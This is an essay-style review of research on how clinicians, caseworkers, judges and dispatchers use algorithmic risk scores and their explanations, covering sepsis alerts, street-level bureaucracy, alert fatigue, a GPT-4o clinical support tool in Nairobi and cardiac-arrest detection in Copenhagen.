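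They described TREWS as "a second pair of eyes". It drew their attention to a patient, helped them decide whom to see next, and reminded the team of treatments that were due. Doctors insisted that they still made the diagnosis themselves. An alert might make them think of another possibility, but they would not admit to being swayed by an alert. One said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see", and several stressed what they learned at the bedside.

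None of the 20 clinicians fully understood the model. Some assumed that it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's old alert had, but it combined them using patterns learned from past patients. Although a few were curious, they did not think that following its logic in a particular case would change what they did. They asked where it came from and how it had been tested. An emergency doctor wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build the model and which to validate it, and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own. Another clinician wanted to understand the motivation behind the tool, because using it meant "applying the judgment of the creators". Many used it because a colleague or department head recommended it. They could also ask the developers questions at staff meetings.

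Henry and colleagues conclude that their interviewees did not regard an explanation of the model's calculations as a main reason to use the tool. This is the clearest statement of the view from people using a live system, but TREWS did give some reasons for its alerts. Its page listed the measurements that the model had used and starred the most important ones. Clinicians had little time to explore that feature, so the interviews can't establish what would have happened without it. The developers had also set the alert to wait until the patient showed signs of organ damage, so doctors could check the prediction at the bedside and had less need for an explanation. When asked what would persuade them to act before any symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned trial evidence, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis.

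Another reason for caution is that Suchi Saria, who developed TREWS and co-wrote the interview study, founded Bayesian Health, which sells medical AI. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that the tool flagged thousands of cases before staff had identified them. This is encouraging, but a hospital also needs to know what doctors did in response to the flags.

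### The argument from validation

Philosophers have argued that where causal knowledge is thin, careful testing protects patients better than a convincing explanation does. People expect experts to give reasons because in some fields the reasons are very good. A structural engineer, for example, can use nearly complete causal knowledge to explain why a bridge will stand. Medicine seldom has such knowledge. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the tissue around it because a plausible theory held that taking more tissue would leave less cancer to return. Trials eventually proved the theory wrong, after many women had undergone the larger operation without benefit. An experienced doctor's judgment is also hard to inspect, and the doctor may come up with reasons for it only afterwards. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand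 it will harm some patients.

Defenders of this view want hospitals to use a model only for the decision it was tested on, to compare it with current care in prospective trials, and to keep auditing it. Many deployed tools would fail those conditions.

Medical critics of explainable AI also object that explanations generated afterwards for a model nobody can read only approximate what the model did. A coloured patch on a chest X-ray may mark the area that most affected the output, but the doctor must guess what about that area mattered, and can usually think of a reason. The explanation may then increase confidence in a wrong prediction as easily as in a right one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help users understand how a system behaves, make clinician and system more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their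 decisions. Help with justifying decisions could have been useful to Duke's nurses, who had to persuade doctors over the phone.

Another reply is that knowing a tool is right about 90 patients in 100 does not show which ten it is wrong about. A February 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a nurse at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, who described a sepsis alert for a patient on dialysis. The alert reportedly prompted intravenous fluids, which could have been inappropriate for that patient, and a clinician intervened. The case offers some support to both sides, because the tool's average performance did not help this patient, but the clinician needed to know about the dialysis, not how the software had reached its conclusion. Explanations would be more useful when nothing so obvious in the record contradicts the alert.

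Prescribing has the same problem, since trials of lithium also yield averages. But doctors have spent decades learning who should not take lithium, and the drug does not change. A model's accuracy can slip as a hospital's patients and records change, so its validation goes out of date in a way that a drug's mostly does not. Duke's developers kept monitoring their model for this reason.

A much-discussed pneumonia model, which ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, illustrates the disagreement. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, which saved them. Using the ranking to decide who needed intensive care would have sent the wrong people home. Defenders of validation are right that the model correctly predicted deaths under usual care and that nobody should have used it for another question. But somebody has to notice that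 the question has changed, which is easier with a model that people can read.

### Newer evidence and what the view predicts

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the claim that testing matters but leaves the claim about explanations more open. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke's model on emergency patients at another health system, Summa Health. The model performed well at all four sites, with a 91 to 96 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it. But precision, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, averaged only about 18 to 25 percent across possible alert thresholds, so staff at Summa would still have to sort out many false alarms, as Duke's nurses did. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, describes such success at outside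 hospitals as uncommon and contrasts it with a sepsis model from the records company Epic, which performed poorly in an outside test.

Clinicians still want explanations. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in primary care* found that trust was "fundamentally relational", which fits the view, but it also found continuing worry about systems whose workings users could not interpret. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, also from 2026, cites interviews in which clinical professionals called explanations essential, particularly when they disagreed with the AI. A good average record also helps least in those cases. However, these were stated wishes, and the Colorado screeners hardly used the explanations they had wanted.

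A complaint about a tool in use is stronger evidence. In 2023 UC Davis Health, in California, gave patients on its bone marrow transplant unit a chest sensor called BioButton that tracked their vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there for 17 years, told Scientific American that its alerts were "vague". They flagged a change in vital signs without giving specifics, and she often followed them up and found nothing. Specifics might have let her dismiss a false alarm in seconds, although supporters of the view could fairly blame the false alarms themselves.

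Trials of simpler alerts can't show whether testing and colleagues do more than explanations. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial in which software alerted staff when a patient showed at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Anyone can see why such an alert fired, so even a large benefit would be weak evidence about tools that give no reasons.

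If this view is right, a tool that gives no reasons can still improve outcomes, provided somebody has validated it for the decision at hand and somebody is accountable for it afterwards. A child-protection trial in Colorado has already reported good results from a score without reasons. That one result is enough to show that such a tool can help, but showing that testing and colleagues do more than explanations requires a comparison, for instance between wards where a nurse phones the doctor about an unexplained score and wards where the doctor gets the score and its reasons on a screen, with no call. Duke introduced the model, the nurses and the committee together, so we can't tell from its experience what each contributed.

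## The view that officials use explanations to manage discretion and blame

Scholars of public administration start from the worker's position in an agency, while designers and defenders of testing both ask how she can reach a good decision. A screener who closes a report about a hungry pupil may have to defend that choice months later to a supervisor, a judge or a reporter. These scholars expect her to look for reasons, or come up with her own, when someone can demand them, because reasons help her keep her discretion (the room to choose within the rules) and protect her from blame if the case goes wrong.

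This view draws on Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which argued that teachers, police officers, judges and welfare workers in effect make public policy, because a policy amounts to their decisions in individual cases. Lipsky was not writing about risk scores, so applying his theory to their explanations is an inference, which field studies have only partly tested.

### Too many cases and unclear goals

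People often enter these jobs hoping to respond to each person's needs, but they face large classes or caseloads and learn to handle people in bulk. A police officer, for example, learns to recognise types of confrontation and treats each new one as an instance of its type. Managers may never have approved such shortcuts, but the agency often depends on them.

Front-line staff also often receive vague or conflicting directives, as Zacka (2018) found by combining political theory with eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States. Child-welfare workers, for instance, have to protect children without breaking up families needlessly, and no rule can settle in advance which aim should take priority in a particular home.

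Writing more rules may not reduce discretion. Lipsky describes welfare regulations so long and so often revised that staff could follow only the most basic of them. Police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking a law, so they had to choose whom to arrest. Lipsky also thought the public wants some discretion, because people expect a judge or a teacher to notice when a case is unusual.

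Two of his examples show how workers recover discretion that a rule has taken away. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, told staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. The reform failed. Many staff objected to it, particularly on behalf of the elderly, poor white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies and processed everyone else routinely. Files often went missing, and a clerk could help an applicant by finding the right one.

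The other example concerns doctors in veterans' hospitals. The rules barred them from treating outpatients, except for people awaiting admission who needed something like a blood test before surgery. Many of the patients they put on the waiting list were never admitted. When the system began to allow outpatient treatment, the waiting list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved straight to the new programme. Lipsky inferred that doctors had been treating people as they thought best and recording a reason that satisfied the rule. The recorded reason was a justification, meaning a reason given to others that may differ from the actual reason for the decision.

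Chang and Brewer (2022) point out that Lipsky traced discretion to coping with dilemmas more than to workers' own values. The Boston clerks only partly fit this account, since Lipsky attributed their behaviour to both work pressure and a wish to keep serving certain people. A worker who is only coping may welcome a decision-support score that saves her effort, while a worker with favourites has a reason to cite it selectively.

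### From the street to the screen

Software seemed to offer a way to end this discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how it changed the Dutch office that awarded student grants. Officials there once knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They had few rules and judged each applicant's talent and need. They might give a woman less because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford one could pay for their own studies.

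Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law completed the change to what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, where staff handle cases through a computer and have little left to decide. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer made the decision, and a person considered the case only if the student objected.

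Students later began to enter their own data, and the office started turning into a system-level bureaucracy. In this kind of agency, the computer handles routine cases from start to finish while staff maintain the system, answer questions and deal with complaints. Discretion passes to the designers, who decide how to turn vague legal terms into rules for every applicant. Their interpretations can be wrong, and a Dutch court rejected the one used for travel expenses in the student-grant software. By the same reasoning, whoever set Allegheny County's high-risk threshold at 18 exercised more discretion than any single screener does.

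Researchers disagree about how far software has reduced front-line discretion. *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, a review of the early literature, distinguishes two positions. The "curtailment thesis" holds that software reduces or abolishes this discretion, while the "enablement thesis" holds that software gives workers and citizens new resources to act with.

Large Dutch agencies provide good evidence that automation curtails officials' discretion. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers made 77 percent of decisions on child-benefit applications in 2014 and decide about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. But they accept that, where the law is complex, workers can still steer a case by choosing what to enter, and they cite Dutch research which found that software had hidden discretion instead of moving it.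 Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that a digital tool gave front-line workers more information about people's circumstances, but that the workers used it only in part and favoured their traditional way of dealing with clients.

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of work. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to "decision-making factories" that apply detailed rules to thousands of similar cases, and they left open whether it would hold for teaching, nursing or policing. A programmer can code the rule "if the child is under 18, pay the benefit", but "if the child is unsafe, investigate" leaves nearly everything to judgment. The claim that automation curtails discretion is therefore convincing for speeding fines but much less so for child protection, where someone may use a score but still has to make and defend the decision.

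### A case nobody foresaw

Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street-Level Algorithms*, applied Lipsky's theory to software. They use "street-level algorithms" to mean programs that make decisions directly about people, filling the gap between a general policy and the case at hand, as a police officer or judge does. They mainly argue that a person who meets a new kind of case can rethink what the rule is for before deciding, while a trained model applies the decision boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence, and its developers can correct it only afterwards.

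Alkhatib and Bernstein's clearest example is Facebook's rules on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photographs, the company allowed such pictures. Its moderators then had to decide whether a picture counted if the baby was not feeding, or if the person at the breast was an adult. They could argue about what the rule was meant to protect before deciding. The software that later took over detecting nudity could only classify pictures based on its training. Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that more training data would not solve the problem, because people keep doing new things.

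The comparison is somewhat generous to officials, who can reflect before deciding but may not when other cases are waiting. Lipsky's police officers sorted people into types because they had no time to think afresh about each one. Still, a supervisor can ask a screener why she failed to notice that a case was unusual, and nobody can usefully ask a model that. When a decision support tool gets a new kind of case wrong, the worker has to answer for the error.

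Alkhatib and Bernstein suggest showing people the past cases that the software treated as similar, so that they can argue that theirs is different. Some screeners objected to judging a family by similar cases, but in an appeal, a list of those cases could help someone show where the comparison fails.

### Recording a score without using it

A judge can let a clerk put a risk score in the file, or even read it out, and then decide as she would have without it. This is symbolic compliance. It differs from an override because the judge may never say she disagrees, and it looks like ordinary use in the records. Allegheny's software can make staff generate a score, but it cannot make them consider it.

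Sociologists use the broader term "decoupling" for a gap between how an organisation means people to use a tool and how they use it. *Algorithms in practice*, Angèle Christin's comparison of criminal courts with web newsrooms, found such a gap in both. Legal professionals and journalists limited the effect of algorithms on their work by dragging their feet, gaming the software and criticising it openly. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes the evidence of decoupling in court studies as consistent, but those studies found that court staff had mixed opinions of the scores and that some used them more than others. Symbolic compliance would explain part of that pattern, but so would disagreement among colleagues.

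An agency might keep an unused score because it makes the agency's procedures look objective. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* presents this argument about pretrial hearings, where judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It also presents the opposing argument that scores damage the courts' legitimacy by entrenching existing inequalities.

But the recommendations that accompany scores can affect judges' decisions. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to "reputational cover", meaning that if a released defendant is arrested again for a violent crime, the judge can point out that the official tool recommended leniency.

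This is hard to reconcile with the idea that court staff comply only superficially. It supports the claim about blame, but only indirectly, because records of decisions can't establish a motive and some judges may have thought the recommendation was right. If Albright is correct, the recommendation itself protected judges from blame. A judge could use it without knowing the reasons behind it, so an explanation display might add little protection.

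### Police officers and court staff

*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. According to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Brayne studied the Los Angeles Police Department's use of PredPol, software that predicts where crimes are likely, and the court tool was a pretrial risk assessment used by prosecutors and judges. Brayne's research in Los Angeles ran from 2013 to 2018 and included interviews and rides in patrol cars, according to the LSE Impact Blog's *Book Review* (2020).

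In both places, supporters presented the tools as more objective and efficient than human judgment. Staff feared that the software would make their skills less valuable and let managers watch them more closely, and they resisted by stalling and by obscuring the data that the systems relied on. Brayne and Christin conclude that the tools moved discretion to parts of the organisation where it was harder to see, and so harder to hold anyone to account for.

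An explanation display would not have eased either fear. A police officer who suspects that software exists partly to monitor him will not be reassured by learning why it sent him to a particular block. A display that recorded whether he had read the explanation could make matters worse. The Allegheny workers who wanted no feedback on their decisions had a similar worry.

This evidence supports the view's claim about discretion better than its claim about explanations. It comes from experienced professionals guarding their judgment, and Brayne and Christin did not set out to compare offices that gave reasons with offices that gave none.

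### Caseworkers and job-centre clerks

Staff at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest had to fit algorithms into many existing procedures. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) draws on eight months at the agency, which served about 900 families and 1,300 children. The researchers attended 55 meetings, conducted 20 interviews and interacted with about 120 employees and outside consultants. Staff used four algorithms every day, for purposes that included planning care for traumatised children, judging whether a foster placement would last and assessing the risk of sex trafficking.

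The researchers analysed each tool with a framework of three connected parts:

| Part | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Human discretion | Professional expertise, value judgments, rules of thumb |
| Bureaucratic process | Resources and constraints, administration and training, laws and policies |
| Algorithm | Relevant data, type of decision support, degree of uncertainty |

The framework is useful because a change in one part can upset another. Saxena and colleagues found that relying heavily on algorithms to serve the agency's procedures could harm caseworkers' discretion, and that algorithms could support discretion only where those procedures fully backed their use. On this account, a good explanation could still fail if the caseworker had no training to use it or no authority to act on it. But the framework is better for organising observations than for testing the view about blame, because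 almost any outcome can fit somewhere among its nine elements.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of ethnography at a child-welfare agency. Caseworkers collected the information that the algorithms needed, and when the tools disrupted decisions or paperwork, they had to fix the problems under the same deadlines as before. Nurses at Duke did much the same after Sepsis Watch arrived. One simple tool at the child-welfare agency improved results for families by basing caseworkers' decisions on an understanding of trauma, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

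In Polish job centres, software sorted unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but almost never did. This looks like curtailment of discretion, with clerks left to approve the software's decisions. It also fits the view that officials manage blame, if clerks faced questions for changing a profile but not for accepting it.

The low rate alone cannot settle the matter. Clerks may have agreed with the profiles or had no time to question them. They may also have had less need to change results if they could influence the answers used to produce them. Zouridis and colleagues describe this kind of steering as one way discretion survives, and a count of overrides would not capture it. To find out, a researcher would have to sit in on the interviews where clerks entered the answers, and ask what happened to a colleague who changed a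 profile.

### Who decides and who answers

The closest evidence on explanations comes from outside government. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. The interviews took place at the workplace and lasted about an hour and a half, and each worker demonstrated the system. Lee and colleagues sorted the systems into three roles, and found that people wanted different things from an explanation in each:

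| Role of the system | Who decides | Who has to answer | What an explanation is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, in healthcare | The clinician | The clinician | Checking the output against one's own judgment |
| Arbiter, in banking | The system | The banker, to the customer | Telling the customer why, and what to do next |
| Manager, in scheduling, hiring and planning | The system sets the default | Anyone who departs from it | Questioning patterns over time |

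Radiologists and other doctors wanted to know when the system was likely to be wrong. One radiologist wanted it to warn him if a scan's quality might limit its performance, or if the patient's data did not match its training data. He also thought experts and trainees needed different explanations, although the system gave everyone the same one.

Bankers needed reasons they could pass on to customers, so a list of technical factors meant only for the banker would have been of limited use. Software approved or refused the loans, but bankers faced the customers who wanted to know why they had been turned down. "They're asking me," one banker said. Another remembered two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and said he could offer only an apology. Bankers also wanted to record circumstances that the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy after a natural disaster.

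In the management cases, people had to explain themselves only when they departed from the system. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Allegheny's high-risk protocol creates a similar imbalance, because a supervisor has to justify screening a report out but not screening it in. A crew member at a chain business said staff followed the automated schedule for a while because somebody came to check, then went back to doing what they preferred.

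This is good evidence that accountability, meaning having to answer to someone who can judge or sanction you, shapes what people want from an explanation. However, every healthcare system in the sample was an assistant and every banking system was an arbiter, so the differences may have come partly from the occupations. The evidence also relies on workers' descriptions of what they needed, and the Colorado screeners showed that such descriptions are an unreliable guide to what people use.

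### Hospitals and firms

Lipsky's theory applies to some hospitals. The doctors in the veterans' system were public employees with heavy demands on them, and they worked around a rule much as the Boston clerks did. But hospital teams often have a clearer goal than welfare offices do. Fear of blame may have played some part in the Duke nurses' calls, but it isn't needed to explain them, because both nurses and doctors wanted sepsis treated promptly.

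Overriding a tool also means something different in medicine. Lee and colleagues' clinicians evaluated and overrode the system's output as part of normal professional practice, whereas doing so in the management cases required a defence. The account of screen-level work also fits hospitals poorly. Hupe observes that nurses and consultants still deal with patients face to face, while other parts of the public sector have replaced such contact with automated systems.

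Lipsky wrote about people who have little choice of school, court or police force and who risk angering an official if they complain. Customers of private firms such as banks can usually go elsewhere, though a banker who has to explain a refusal is in much the same position as a welfare clerk. The crew member with the automated schedule faced pressure from managers and hardly any from the public.

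The newsroom evidence raises a harder problem for the theory, because if web journalists and court staff resist algorithms in the same ways, the cause may be something they share as professionals, such as pride in their judgment. Street-level bureaucracy would then be one setting for a wider pattern. Public officials differ more clearly in that they risk outside blame, after a death or a violent crime, for a decision about someone who had no other agency to turn to.

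### When workers should look for reasons

If this view is right, workers' use of explanations should depend on what they are held accountable for. For example, if Allegheny County added a list of factors to its high-risk protocol, supervisors should open the list more often when they are about to override the default, because they will need material for their justification. However, designers of workplace software would expect the same result, because they think people look for reasons when they disagree with a tool.

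In a fairer test, the county could keep the screen the same but require supervisors to give a written reason for accepting the default in a random half of high-risk reports. If supervisors opened the list of factors more often in that half, having to justify the decision would be the most likely cause. The county could also check usage logs to see when supervisors open the list. A supervisor who opens it only after choosing an outcome is probably looking for support, and may quote the factors that help her case and leave out the others.

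Accountability could also discourage workers from opening explanations. Once a log records that a screener opened a list that mentioned a parent's jail term, she can no longer say that she didn't know about it. Workers who expect managers to search the logs after a tragedy might prefer to keep the list closed. Because the view fits both heavy use of explanations and none, researchers need to establish in advance who can punish the worker, and whether she can be punished for ignoring the listed reasons or for failing to give her own. On this view, people who are protected enough by following a bare recommendation, as Albright's judges may have been, would leave the explanation largely unread.

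## Do people ignore explanations for lack of time?

The evidence that workers ignore explanations mainly for lack of time is fairly limited, partly because researchers count non-use in several ways and most of the counts don't show the reason for it. Lack of time is still the simplest account. Supervisors in Allegheny County decided about ten reports an hour, and Duke's emergency doctors took the nurses' calls in the middle of other work. If lack of time were the whole problem, agencies could solve it by hiring more staff.

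### What counts as non-use

If a county adds a panel of reasons beside its risk score, a screener may never open the panel, or may open it, perhaps by accident, and immediately close it. She may read the reasons but never mention them to her supervisor. She may also read them, and even discuss them, but make the same decision she would have made without them.

Each possibility calls for different evidence. A usage log covers the first two, though only something like eye-tracking can record where the screener looked while the panel was open. To study discussion, a researcher has to record it or be present. To learn whether the reasons had any effect, a researcher needs similar decisions made without them, because a screener who read the reasons and screened the report in might have done so anyway. Lack of time is a good explanation when a screener never opens the panel, but a poor one when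 she reads and discusses the reasons and they have no effect.

A simple log of when people open explanations can yield very different opening rates. In an invented example, an office of 20 screeners handles 1,000 reports in a month. The software scores 800 of them and offers a panel of reasons with each score. Screeners open the panel for 80 reports but close it within two seconds on 20 of them. They disagree with the score on 100 reports and open the panel for 50 of those. Fifteen of the 20 screeners open it at least once.

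| What the researcher counts (invented figures) | Non-use |
|---|---|
| All reports where nobody opened the panel | 920 of 1,000 (92%) |
| Scored reports where nobody opened it | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Scored reports where nobody kept it open for more than two seconds | 740 of 800 (92.5%) |
| Reports where the screener disagreed with the score and left it closed | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Screeners who never opened it | 5 of 20 (25%) |

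From this log, a critic of explanations could correctly report 90 percent and a designer 50 percent. The 92 percent figure is the least useful because it includes 200 reports that had no explanation to open. None of the rates shows whether people ignore explanations for lack of time. To find out, the office would have to compare reports that arrived when the queue was long with those that arrived when it was short.

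### Drug alerts and reminders

Doctors were dismissing warnings from prescribing software long before machine-learning scores came with explanations. A typical drug alert includes a short explanation, since it names the allergy or the other drug that makes the prescription risky. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of alerts. People usually blamed "alert fatigue", but the term had at least two meanings. Clinicians might have too much information to sort through in the time they had, or they might stop noticing an alert they had seen many times.

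Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas in the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of primary care clinics in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the software produced about 1.27 million reminders for recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders, while clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts.

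Neither the number of patients a clinician saw in a year nor the number of visits made a difference to acceptance. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 percent with each additional reminder per visit. It also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated one the clinician had already received about the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and nearly a third of drug alerts were such repeats. The researchers also followed six new reminders from their launch and found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to them.

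The measure of workload was crude, which weakens this evidence against haste. A part-time doctor who rushed through every clinic would have counted as having little work. More reminders in one appointment also leave less time for each, so haste could explain part of that effect. The result for repeats is harder to explain by haste. A doctor who considered a warning in March and decided that the patient needed both drugs has no reason to study it again in June, even with time to spare.

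These acceptance rates don't measure reading, either. The researchers counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it suggested. A clinician who read the reminder carefully and then decided against the vaccine would count the same as one who never looked at it.

Some hospitals try to learn more from overrides by requiring prescribers to give a reason. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from 2026, lists this among the proposed remedies for alert fatigue and reports that single-site studies have shown it to be feasible. Feasibility doesn't show that the reasons are informative, because a prescriber may have weighed the warning or may have typed the shortest text the software would accept. The doctors in Lipsky's veterans' hospitals recorded whatever reason satisfied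 the rule. Ancker and colleagues point out that overrides are often medically justified, but some have led to serious harm, and somebody has to check the typed reason against the patient's chart to tell which kind an override was.

The same review describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts in a shift overrode more of them, and felt less vigilant, than nurses who received fewer than 10. That fits the New York result, but the study relied partly on nurses' own reports and collected data at only one point in time, so it can't establish that the alerts caused the difference.

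When people dismiss an alert because it appears at the wrong moment, the cause is easily mistaken for lack of time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from 2026, clinicians reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One described an alert about updating the patient's resuscitation status, which was not why they had opened the chart: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal." That clinician might have closed the alert even with time to spare. Clinicians also named time pressure as a cause of fatigue, along with alerts that were irrelevant to their role.

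### Red alerts in Nairobi

Newer tools can write a fresh explanation for each patient, which should at least prevent stale warnings. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, has one called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship and treat almost everything. While the officer types, a large language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o) checks the notes in the background and returns a colour, a rationale for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the officer must view and acknowledge before continuing.

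An earlier version, launched in February 2024, worked only when the officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60 percent of visits and often failed to act on correct advice. Penda then rebuilt it to run automatically, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Several of them worked for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

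Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The comparison covered 39,849 visits. Penda's main measure of use was the share of visits "left in red", where the last check of at least one part of the notes was still red.

At first this share was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. Korom and colleagues suggest that officers may not have seen the alerts, may not have read them, or may have read them and decided against the advice. Penda's staff observed every clinic in person and found that the software slowed down when many people used it at once. They also learned that some officers wrote up their notes late, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine.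 A similar problem had come up in earlier tests, where officers found it awkward to take back a plan they had just explained to the patient.

Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, managers and respected colleagues coached the officers and praised those who did well. They also told each officer how often he or she left visits in red and how that compared with peers. By the end, officers with the tool left about 20 percent of visits in red, while the share in the other group stayed at 40 percent.

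The faster software and the coaching overlapped, so their separate effects are unknown. But the programme did not give officers fewer patients. Officers with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it, and the gap widened as the number of checks in a visit rose. Acting on the advice evidently takes time, but officers seem to have made that time once the advice arrived promptly and managers were coaching them to act on it. This suggests that the shortage was partly a matter of priorities. The officers with the highest rates were an exception and slipped back towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that they had lost interest in general.

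A falling rate doesn't prove that officers read the rationales. They could clear some red alerts just by typing in a missing detail, and officers' notes did grow longer with the tool. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. This is reassuring, but the physicians were also judging from the notes.

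In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts were not reliably visible and the software's log did not yet record acknowledgements.

### The trial that followed

Four days after that study ended, a randomized trial began at 16 Penda clinics with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the result favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.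 Failures were so rare that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, one of the researchers told NPR (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*).

The trial is more informative about use. The researchers added no incentives or enforcement, and they had experts review 1,000 red alerts along with what the officers did next:

| Response to the red alert | Alerts | Experts judged the response justified |
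|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 |
| Followed in part | 573 | 86 |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 |

The experts considered about 92 percent of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Poor advice therefore accounts for few of the alerts that officers disregarded. The experts had the advantage of judging afterwards, without patients waiting, but 18 justified refusals out of 232 is still low.

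These 232 refusals, 23 percent of red alerts, are not directly comparable to the 20 percent of visits left in red in the earlier study. The earlier figure is a share of all visits, including those that never produced a red alert. By the end of that study, about 35 percent of visits with the tool started with a red alert. If the visits that ended in red were mostly the same ones, officers left a red alert in place in more than half of the visits that had any. Also, an officer who followed half the advice in the trial might well have left the visit in red by the earlier measure.

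Consultations in the trial lasted a median of 11 minutes with or without the tool. Officers may have taken the quick part of the advice and skipped the rest because they were rushed. They may also have disagreed with the rest or found it irrelevant. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who uses AI Consult, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She also said AI Consult's recommendations are seldom wrong but help her only about half the time.

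### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Few workers have less time than a dispatcher on an emergency call. If the patient's heart has stopped, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says, send help and talk the caller through chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of software that analysed calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, the software estimated the chance of a cardiac arrest from the words spoken so far. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher a conspicuous alert or kept it hidden.

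Among confirmed arrests that the software had detected, dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent when they saw the alert (296 of 318) and 90.5 percent when they did not (304 of 336). The difference could easily be due to chance. Dispatchers who saw the alert were not noticeably faster either. They recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with about 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared.

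Lack of time to read is an unlikely cause, because the alert took only a glance and the paper describes no reasons displayed with it. False alarms are a more likely cause, since about 82 percent of the alerts shown to dispatchers were for patients with no confirmed cardiac arrest. Dispatchers who heeded an alert were supposed to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. Since most alerts were wrong, it was sensible to wait a few more seconds to hear whether the patient was breathing. Blomberg and colleagues regret not having trained the dispatchers more, but they also want a model that raises fewer false alarms. Training alone would probably not have made dispatchers trust this model.

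The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit. Its planners chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised more than 90 percent of the arrests in the comparison. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, the gain would have been just under ten points. Following every alert would still have meant recognising the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed with the alert on the screen.

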